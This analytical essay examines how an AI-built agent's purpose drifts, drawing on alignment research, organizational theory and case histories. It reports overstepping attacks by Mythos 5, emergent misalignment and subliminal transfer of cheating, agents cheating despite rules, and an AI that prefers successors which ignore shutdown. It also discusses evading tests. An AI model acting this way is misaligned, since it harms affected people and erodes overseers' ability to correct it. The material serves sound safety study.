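Copies of a single model presumably share even more, but they do not behave identically. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of AISI's 43 runs. This variation helps with review, since one copy may catch what another missed. It also gives a large team more chances to go wrong. If each of ten agents oversteps independently with probability 9/43, at least one will do so about 90% of the time.

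The AISI experiments also suggest a simple way to make copies more useful as reviewers. The same models that went ahead with the attack often gave the right answer when asked directly whether it would do harm. A second copy that was asked this question, and had no task to finish, might therefore have objected. It would be better not to give that copy the first one's notes. The further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more often it answered that its target was simulated, though the evidence had not changed. A reviewer that starts from the worker's summary may adopt the same kind of excuse.

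## Founding charters and program code

A reviewer needs a standard for judging an agent's conduct, and the obvious one is what the founder wrote down. A charity's founder writes a charter in ordinary language, which other people have to interpret. Because an AI-built agent is a program, its founder can specify some parts of it completely, leaving nobody any room to reinterpret them, but those parts usually contain little of the agent's purpose.

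### Why every charter has gaps

Suppose the charter of the wells charity requires the staff to test every well twice a year and close any that are unsafe. It doesn't cover a landowner who refuses to let the testers in, or a drought in which a slightly polluted well is the only water for miles. The founder could add clauses for both, but another case the charter doesn't cover would come up the next year.

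Economists call an agreement with no gaps a complete contingent contract. It specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible state of the world, and it is fully enforceable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons people rarely write one. Nobody can think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the unlikely ones often costs more than it is worth. Some facts matter to both sides but can't be proved in court. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide. Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. A farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has not really agreed to deliver them if a hurricane destroys the crop.

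Designers of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and mostly unavoidable, so they suggest borrowing what economists know about managing incomplete contracts. One lesson is that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can worsen performance on the rest. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, which will lead them to neglect whatever the tests leave out. By the same reasoning, the founder of an agent that looks after wells should perhaps not reward it for the number of tests it runs on them.

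People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps from outside the contract. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. If they broke it, the employer might deduct its cost from their pay, other employers might hear about it, and they would probably feel bad. Lawyers call the unwritten parts of such an agreement implied terms.

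Writing the implied terms down would be hopeless because they depend so much on circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for people who are bleeding to death, the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult a community's norms as a person does.

The robot in the example had only its reward function, whereas a current language model has learned a great deal about vases from human writing and would normally go around one. This considerably narrows the difference between a charity's staff and an AI-built agent. But a model can still fail to act on a norm it has learned. For example, Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks that it said, when asked, would hurt a real person.

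### Code, instructions and weights

An agent built around a language model has a harness, a prompt and a set of weights, and its founder can specify each to a different degree.

The harness is ordinary code, and its author has written out everything it does. If the harness limits the agent's spending to $2,000 a month, the agent can't gradually start treating the limit as $2,500, as a board of trustees easily could by making one reasonable exception after another.

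The code's effect still depends on things outside it. Suppose one line closes a well whenever the test kit's arsenic reading is above 10. The kit measures in micrograms per liter, and 10 is the World Health Organization's guideline. Later, the kit's maker switches to milligrams per liter. A badly polluted well with 50 micrograms per liter now produces a reading of 0.05, so the computer leaves it open, even though nobody has changed the code and the computer has followed it exactly. A human tester would very likely have noticed that the readings had dropped at every well and questioned it.

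The prompt is in ordinary language, so it has the same gaps as a charter. "Keep the wells safe at reasonable cost" is no more precise in a prompt than in a charter. The agent may also have instructions that its founder has never seen. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that companies generally add hidden system prompts to what their users write and filter the model's output. An AI that builds an agent on a company's model therefore writes only some of the agent's instructions.

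The weights are exact in a different way. Each is a number in a file, and together with the input and any random choices, they determine the model's output. But a language model has hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can read its goals from them. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even if AI agents are optimizers, we cannot be sure what they are optimizing. Similarly, an employer with a complete map of an inspector's brain could not tell from it whether the inspector was honest.

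The claim that AI-built agents are fully specified conflates specifying a mechanism with specifying a purpose. A founder can specify the mechanism, meaning what the machine does at each step, without specifying a purpose. The two specifications may be nearly the same for a simple program, but they differ in any agent that leaves its important decisions to a model.

### Traits that nobody wrote in

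In two lines of experiment, researchers chose all the training data, and the model still acquired traits that nobody had put there.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first of these effects in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. When they then asked the model about unrelated topics, it sometimes recommended crimes or wrote that AI should rule over people. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were hostile or harmful to people. The figure was about 6% on a larger set of 48 questions, which is probably a fairer measure because the researchers had fixed the set in advance.

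Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request said it was for a computer security class, so the code alone can't account for the effect. It seems to matter what sort of assistant would write insecure code for someone who had not asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training on bad code, and that subtly wrong advice has a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found one pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening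 this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. The persona was apparently already in the model, one of many learned from human writing, and the narrow training strengthened it.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect less general than it first appeared. It reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Those two were the largest of their kind in the study, with more than 200 billion weights each, so the low count is limited reassurance about large models. The effect also appeared late in training, after the models had learned 93% of the task on average, so a developer who stops early can often avoid it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models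 it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models from Alibaba.

The evidence about repair matters more for correction. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost instant repair at first, but found that the speed was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the length difference was a flaw in the repair data used by *An Emergent Mirage*, and that the criticism doesn't refute the misalignment itself.

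*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more troubling result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. After that, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when they added a system prompt that resembled the original coding data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. A founder who repaired an agent this way would see it pass the test. If the agent's work happened to resemble the bad examples years later, its conduct would change, and an observer would probably call that drift, even though the trait had been there all along.

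### An owl in the numbers

The other effect is what Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In 2025 they showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but properly formatted numbers and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. The preference did not pass between models with different starting points, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

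Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Suppose the student's weights are *θ* and the teacher's are *θ* + Δ, where Δ is small and includes whatever makes the teacher like owls. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

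$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\left(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0.$$

The result is never negative, whatever the input. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher in general, including in its animal preferences. If the two models start from different weights, they do not share *J*, and the argument fails. The argument also covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait transfers. It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher in the owl experiment had only a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) addresses this case by showing that such a prompt acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, which the student learns to imitate.

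Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trace it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. In their experiments, transmission was strongest with medium-sized corrections and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. A student model that had learned a fondness for wolves under one system prompt generally lost most of it under another. Their explanation may not cover the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

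Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, have since passed on more complicated behaviors. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. In another, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. These students were also trained with LoRA, so the experiments don't resolve Nief and colleagues' objection, but they do show that a teacher can pass on a conditional rule or a habit of cheating through this channel.

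A teacher may not be necessary. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on truly random numbers and changed the models' favorite animal just by leaving certain numbers out.

The practical risk for an AI founder is in fine-tuning an agent on the founder's own output, which is a natural and inexpensive way to train one. Any quirk the founder has, even one that people later remove from the founder, may reach the agent through records that look harmless to every reader. Having an honest reviewer read all the training data would not help, but inspecting the weights might help a little. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the change in the trained model's weights, without access to the training data. None of this applies directly to a prompted copy, because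 the founder does not change its weights, though someone did originally train them.

### The Barnes Foundation and The DAO

A founder might respond by moving as much as possible out of the model and into rules that need no interpretation. Human founders have occasionally tried something similar, and two were unusually thorough.

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings, including 181 by Renoir and 69 by Cézanne. In 1922 he set up a foundation in Merion, just outside Philadelphia, to teach people to look at art. He arranged the pictures in groups with ironwork and furniture, and regarded the arrangements as part of the teaching. The foundation's indenture, its founding legal document, required every painting to stay where it was after Barnes and his wife died, and barred the trustees from lending or selling any of them. Barnes also left an endowment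 of about $10 million and limited the trustees largely to investing it in safe bonds.

Barnes died in 1951. Inflation reduced the value of the bonds, lawsuits in the 1990s used up much of what remained, and by the early 2000s the foundation was nearly out of money. In 2002 the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia. Three large charities had offered to help raise $150 million for a new building there and an endowment. The judge approved the move in December 2004, and the new museum opened in May 2012. Its galleries reproduce the old rooms, with the pictures in the same positions.

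Whether this was drift is still disputed. The trustees broke one of the founder's plainest instructions, and some of Barnes's former students fought them for years. But the foundation still teaches from the same arrangements, and many more people see them. Barnes had given precise instructions about both the arrangement of the walls and investment in bonds, and the trustees eventually could not afford to follow both. Someone then had to decide what purpose the arrangements served, and a judge could hear arguments about it.

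The DAO tried to do without such a judge. The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Investors would vote on projects, and the program would pay out the money. In April and May 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Anyone could read the code, and the published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words.

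The code also let investors withdraw their money. In simplified form, the program looked up how much an investor was owed, sent that amount, and only then recorded the payment. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. On June 17, 2016, someone used a recipient program that immediately requested another withdrawal. The DAO's program had not yet recorded the first payment, so it paid again. The attacker repeated this and took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million at the time.

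The code permitted every step. If the code was the whole agreement, it is hard to say what rule the attacker had broken, but almost everyone else involved could see that using a loophole to take a third of the fund's money went against the fund's purpose. A built-in delay held the money for several weeks while people argued. On July 20 most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted a new version of the ledger that moved the ether to a program from which the investors could reclaim it. A minority objected that nobody should alter the ledger because of a bad bargain, and they kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

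The DAO's code was misspecified from the first day and ran exactly as written, so its failure was not drift. A large group of people outside the program saved the investors because they understood what it was for, had time to act, and had the power to overrule it. The Barnes trustees also needed outsiders, but they had noticed the problem themselves, whereas a program has no trustees to do so unless its founder provides for them.

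### Trusting a successor's proofs

Because program code is exact, mathematicians can also prove things about it, so an AI founder might prove, before starting an agent, that the agent will keep the founder's goal. No founder of a charity has had such a guarantee. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, explores this idea. Its abstract describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

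They ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □*P* for "*P* has a proof in *T*". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

The formula in brackets means "if *P* has a proof in *T*, then *P* is true". Löb showed that *T* can prove this formula only for statements it can already prove, even though the formula seems to express a harmless confidence in one's own reasoning and one would like to prove it for every *P*. If *T* could prove it for "one equals two", *T* would also prove that one equals two.

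Suppose an AI founder reasons in *T* and wants to build an agent that also reasons in *T*. The agent will take an action only if it finds a proof that the action keeps the wells safe. The founder can't predict what the agent will do, since if it could, a fixed list of steps would have been enough. So it has to trust the agent's proofs in general, which means proving, for every action *a*, that if *T* proves *a* is safe, then *a* is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every action is safe, including pouring arsenic down the wells. A founder that reasons consistently therefore can't get this general guarantee.

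The founder can prove that a logic is trustworthy only if it is weaker than the founder's own, so it can build an agent that uses such a logic. But that agent faces the same limit when it builds a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each agent in the sequence must therefore use a weaker logic than the one before, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Several authors have found ways around parts of the difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but leaving all decisions to the first. This avoids the difficulty but removes most of the reason for building a second agent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and offers two replacements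 that remain consistent.

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents who reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches proofs that certain agents who maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One assumption of the proofs is that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks, which seems reasonable. Another is, roughly, that whenever some overall policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each single action in that policy at least as highly as its own choice. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes much of what they wanted to show, and describe the resulting trust as resting on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

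Even a complete answer would give only a conditional guarantee. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that any proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely various observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is. A proof that the agent keeps the wells safe, for example, would have to assume something about the test kits. AI systems can now produce enormous computer-checked proofs, but these require an exact statement to prove, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. For an agent built around a language model, nobody knows how to turn "this agent will go on caring about the wells" into an exact statement.

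People have always chosen successors by their record and character, without proof. AI founders might have had the advantage of proof, but the Löbian obstacle leaves them, for now, with the same sort of evidence that people use. The obstacle is therefore no reason to think that AI-built agents will drift more than charities do.

### Successors that can be stopped

A founder that can't guarantee an agent will keep its purpose should at least make sure that someone can correct the agent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the failure. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it creates new systems,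 so any agents it builds must be corrigible too. Without this last requirement, people could stop a founder while an agent it had built kept running with no stop command.

Soares and colleagues tested the requirement on a method called utility indifference, which adapts an idea of Armstrong's. It aims to make an AI not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button, so that it has no reason to prevent or provoke the press. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the value the AI gets from its normal task and *U*<sub>S</sub> the value it gets from shutting down properly. Before the button matters, the AI takes some action *a*, such as building a machine. Its overall utility is

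$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

where the adjustment is

$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The adjustment makes the AI expect the same utility either way and compensates it for any damage the action does to the shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose, with invented figures, that making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work and loses 1 unit of value, while machines that keep running after a shutdown count as a loss of 1,000.

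| Machines the AI builds | Normal value | Shutdown value | Adjustment | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The AI prefers machines that ignore the button, 100 to 99. Raising the penalty to a million would not change this, because the adjustment would grow to match it. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an AI of this kind will not sacrifice anything, however small, to make its successors obey a shutdown command. Requiring it to ensure obedient successors no matter what would not work either, because the AI might then spend vast resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. The researchers knew of no proposal that met all their requirements.

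This result concerns one utility function, and today's language models do not choose their actions by calculating it. A founder that writes a harness can usually add a stop command in a few lines, but the worry is that nothing in its task gives it a reason to. An AI whose only aim is safe wells gains nothing from a command that lets somebody switch off the agent looking after the wells, and it will probably lose something. People who want agents two or three steps removed from them to be correctable will have to request this explicitly, and then check that the agents can be corrected.

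### What belongs in code

Exact code removes one common way for drift to begin. A charity's trustees can keep the words "reasonable cost" for fifty years while the amount they consider reasonable slowly falls. A spending limit coded in a harness can't drift in this way. A prompt is only partly protected, because its interpretation should be fairly stable while the same model is in use but can change suddenly when somebody replaces the model.

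A mistaken rule written in code lasts as long as a correct one would, and nobody interprets it according to its intent in the meantime. The line that compared milligrams with micrograms could leave unsafe wells open for decades. In a charity, that error would have had to get past a tester, a manager and probably some people who fell ill and knew where to complain. Moving a purpose from people into code makes drift less likely to start, but it can also turn a small initial mistake into a very long lapse. Since nobody gets a founding document entirely right, this trade looks bad for the purpose overall.

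Writing rules permanently into an agent's code looks much better when the rules are few and narrow. Spending limits, stop commands and a requirement that someone outside approve any change to the agent's instructions are easy to state exactly, and they are useful because nobody can talk their way around them. They also leave people able to correct everything else. Albert Barnes did nearly the reverse when he fixed his foundation's investments and the position of every picture, but left a court to work out how the foundation could change.

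## Passing a purpose on: retelling and exact copying

Only a few narrow rules can be written in code, so a founder has to convey most of the purpose in words. In a charity, the founder explains it to a director, who explains it to managers and testers, and each of them eventually explains the job to a successor. Everyone understands the purpose a little differently and passes on their own version. An AI founder should be able to avoid this kind of drift by copying its instructions exactly, but in practice agents also do a lot of retelling.

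### How people change what they pass on

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments on retelling in *Remembering* (1932). Each person in a chain reproduced a story or an argument from memory for the next person. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognizable cat. The participants were often satisfied with their work and believed they had left out only unimportant details.

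The changes tended to go in a particular direction. When English readers retold a Native American story about a battle with ghosts, canoes became boats and the ghosts gradually disappeared. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose each person in a chain hears some words *d* and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible purpose *h* is, given those words and their own prior expectations *P*(*h*). They then pick a purpose at random according to those probabilities and describe it to the next person. If the current person has purpose *h* with probability *Q*(*h*), the next one has purpose *h*′ with probability

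$$Q'(h')=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\sum_h P(d\mid h)\,Q(h).$$

If *Q* is the prior *P*, the inner sum becomes *P*(*d*), the overall chance of hearing those words, and the outer sum gives *P*(*h*′) again. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there. Under fairly mild conditions every chain eventually reaches it, and the founder's words affect only how long that takes.

Real people do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the tendency is familiar. Suppose the founder of the wells charity wanted the remote wells tested first, while most people who run charities expect a charity to help as many people as it can. After enough changes of director, the charity will probably test the village wells first, and everyone will think that was the original purpose.

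### Control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson used Bartlett's results in 1967 to explain why firms do not grow without limit. In Williamson's model, instructions pass down through levels of managers and information passes back up. Each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what their superior intends. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-offs between top and bottom, so the share of the top manager's intentions that survives is

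$$a^{\,n-1}.$$

With five levels and *a* = 0.9, this is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With *a* = 0.99, it is 96%. Williamson called the missing share "control loss". It occurs even when everyone wants what the boss wants, because people misunderstand each other. Any conflict of interest makes it worse.

A firm can cut the number of levels by giving each manager more people to supervise, but then each person gets less attention. A charity with 625 testers needs five levels if every manager supervises five people, and three if every manager supervises 25. Suppose close supervision gives *a* = 0.9 and loose supervision gives *a* = 0.8. The five-level charity then keeps 66% of the director's intentions and the three-level one keeps 64%, so removing two levels of managers does not improve control.

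A steady control loss, like a steady agency cost, is not in itself drift. The loss becomes drift when the hand-offs happen one after another over time, as when each director learns the purpose from the previous one. Then *n* counts directors, and it keeps rising for as long as the charity lasts.

Some instructions survive being passed down a hierarchy better than others. A survey of 215 departments, based on 2,363 questionnaires, compared managers' control over what their staff produced with their control over how staff behaved. Control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control over behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. So "test every well twice a year" will probably reach the testers more or less intact, but whether they follow "explain each result to the people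 who drink from the well" may depend on who runs the district.

Williamson's *a* is constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, let it vary in a simulation of one boss and one worker, both honest and doing their best. The boss has to ask the worker for the information needed to give good orders. A slightly misinformed boss asks slightly wrong questions, the worker slightly misunderstands them, and the answers can leave the boss worse informed for the next round. In eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently. The other two collapsed when the researchers extended them.

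They conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, but say their model "does not prove anything". That caution is justified, because there was no collapse in an earlier version, where the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions. Collapse appeared only when they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, so that poor questions got disproportionately poor answers. They cite Bartlett's finding that people distort most what makes least sense to them, which supports a curve of some kind but doesn't establish how steep it is.

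Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject a 1980 model by the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, in which effective monitoring stops errors from piling up. They object that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. This seems to overlook that a tester who can read the founder's own words can correct a manager's mistake about them. The formula *a*ⁿ⁻¹ applies only when each person hears the purpose from the previous one and nobody checks it against the original.

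### Keeping the original

A charity can preserve its charter but not the people who first read it, whereas an AI founder can preserve both the text and the weights of the model that understood it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suppose that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution run by such systems could keep a purpose for millions of years, but say much less about whether anyone would want it to.

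Digital copies also suffer errors. A worn disk or a stray particle can flip a bit, one of the zeros and ones in which a computer stores everything. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each of three copies has a given bit wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

With *p* = 1/1,000 this is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. Modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for very long calculations. The errors have to be independent, so the copies must be kept in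 different places, where a fire that destroys one data center can't destroy them all.

Bartlett's participants could not have done this, because they did not know which details they had changed and had no original to compare their version with.

Storing a model also preserves far more than storing a text. Franklin Roosevelt had died by the time the March of Dimes took up birth defects, so nobody could ask him whether it should. But an AI that sets up an agent to look after wells could leave a copy of itself, and someone could restart that copy twenty years later to judge whether the agent was still doing what the AI had intended. This requires the founder to have its own weights, and most agents now run on models that companies rent out and eventually withdraw. If the founder has kept only its prompt, people will have to interpret it much as a charity's trustees interpret an old charter.

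### Resets and their limits

Finnveden and colleagues admit that error correction does not stop an agent from changing as it learns. Error correction ensures that the computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but the agent's values can still change. An agent has to learn about its district to do its job, and if its values are a mixture of habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, learning can shift them. Learning can also shift the concepts in its goal. An agent told to close unsafe wells may learn that arsenic does some harm at any dose, and then it is no longer obvious what "unsafe" means.

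They suggest several ways an institution could limit this:

- It can reset its workers often to a state it has tested thoroughly.
- If a job requires long experience, less experienced copies can supervise the worker. They may not be able to judge everything it does, but they can block anything catastrophic.
- For an important decision, it can restart several copies of the original and give each a different summary of the situation, with the arguments in a different order. If their answers depend on the order, something other than the purpose is affecting them.
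- If some subject reliably makes the copies disagree, the institution can avoid it. In the extreme case it could stop all philosophical or technological progress.

Frequent resets are effective because they limit how long a lapse can last. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to drift each day, and nobody corrects it. After ten years, the chance that it has drifted is about 97%. If somebody instead resets it every week, and each reset removes the drift completely, it is off purpose on only about 0.4% of days, even though its daily chance of starting to drift is the same.

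Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. But they assume that someone has already solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, at least for systems of roughly human ability. Without that solution, exact copying preserves a wrong purpose as faithfully as a right one, and the original will approve of any mistakes its successors share with it.

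The restarted original knows nothing about the last twenty years, so it also has to rely on a briefing, and whoever writes the briefing can influence its verdict without lying. Using several different briefings would reduce this problem, but adding more copies won't correct a blind spot they all share. Testing has a similar weakness. Finnveden and colleagues expect that testers as clever as the system they are testing can build convincing tests, but concede that some situations are too long or complicated to simulate. An agent that recognized such situations could behave badly only in them.

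An old copy may also be too conservative. If it lacks information about a new pollutant, it may reject a sensible change of test kit as a departure from the original purpose, and an institution that obeyed it would become rigid, as the Barnes Foundation did. Finnveden and colleagues say that many people would want their values to change through reflection, and that constantly resetting minds could be a moral catastrophe if AI systems can suffer. Their more extreme measures seem unattractive for these reasons. But an agent that looks after wells needs to keep its purpose for thirty years rather than a million, and it would be fairly cheap to store its instructions, keep the model and restart it regularly.

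### How agents retell

The founder's text may be stored unchanged while the agent works from a retelling of it. When an agent's context window is nearly full, the harness usually has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. An agent that delegates a task also writes a brief for whoever takes it on. If each hand-off preserves 97% of the purpose, about 54% remains after twenty (0.97²⁰). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of agents, also assuming a 3% loss at each step, and gets a total loss of about 26% after ten steps. We don't yet know whether real models lose that much or whether the loss compounds in this way.

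*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), an early experiment, found that errors accumulate when models repeatedly translate a text into another language and back. Stricter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They asked each model to make a complicated edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then to reverse it. A perfect model would have restored the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, three leading models of the time had lost about 25% of the content on average.

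These losses compounded more slowly than the formula predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip and 81% after ten, whereas a constant rate of loss would have left 72%. GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% after ten, compared with a predicted 56%. Perhaps the most fragile details are lost first. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. An agent could also avoid the problem by having an ordinary program copy whatever should stay the same. But when Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for handling files and running code, the results got slightly worse, and the models still wrote out files more often than they ran code.

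### Knowledge that the world can restore

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight games in a world and remembered all of them, or eight agents played one game each and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. The rules of each world fit in a note of that length, and agents that received such a note from the designer nearly always did well. All six models did worse in the chain than alone. With GPT-6 Astra, a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent does in four games.

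New players who received the full record of earlier games did about as well as a single agent that had played them all, so changing the agent was not the problem. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the whole record, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the worlds where each had lost the most. Asking for more careful notes made little difference.

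People may be better at this. In a 2021 experiment by Michael Tessler and colleagues, chains of eight people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals who could play as often as they liked. Liu points out that the two sets of games differ in ways that could matter, and nobody has yet tested people on the new games.

In GPT-6 Astra's chains, a rule that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 87% of the time. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next 15% of the time. If these rates stay constant and we ignore the few wrong statements, the share *x* of rules in the notes settles where losses equal gains:

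$$0.13\,x=0.15\,(1-x),\quad\text{so}\quad x\approx 0.54.$$

The notes reached about 50%. The share stayed above zero because each player encountered the world again and could rediscover what the last note had left out.

An agent that tests a well can learn that it is polluted, but not that the founder wanted the remote wells tested first. If each hand-off keeps 87% of what is left of the founder's purpose, and nothing restores what is lost, about 25% remains after ten hand-offs.

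### Which instructions disappear

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of rules. Agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original instead of writing new code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model had explicit instructions from the harness to keep such constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out about half a rule on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.7. The lost rules did not cause the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first summary.

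They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before the agent summarized its work. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Likewise, in the 215 departments, control over results survived better than control over behavior. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the restrictions. It can often work out what it is building from its files, but an instruction to stay away from something may exist nowhere else.

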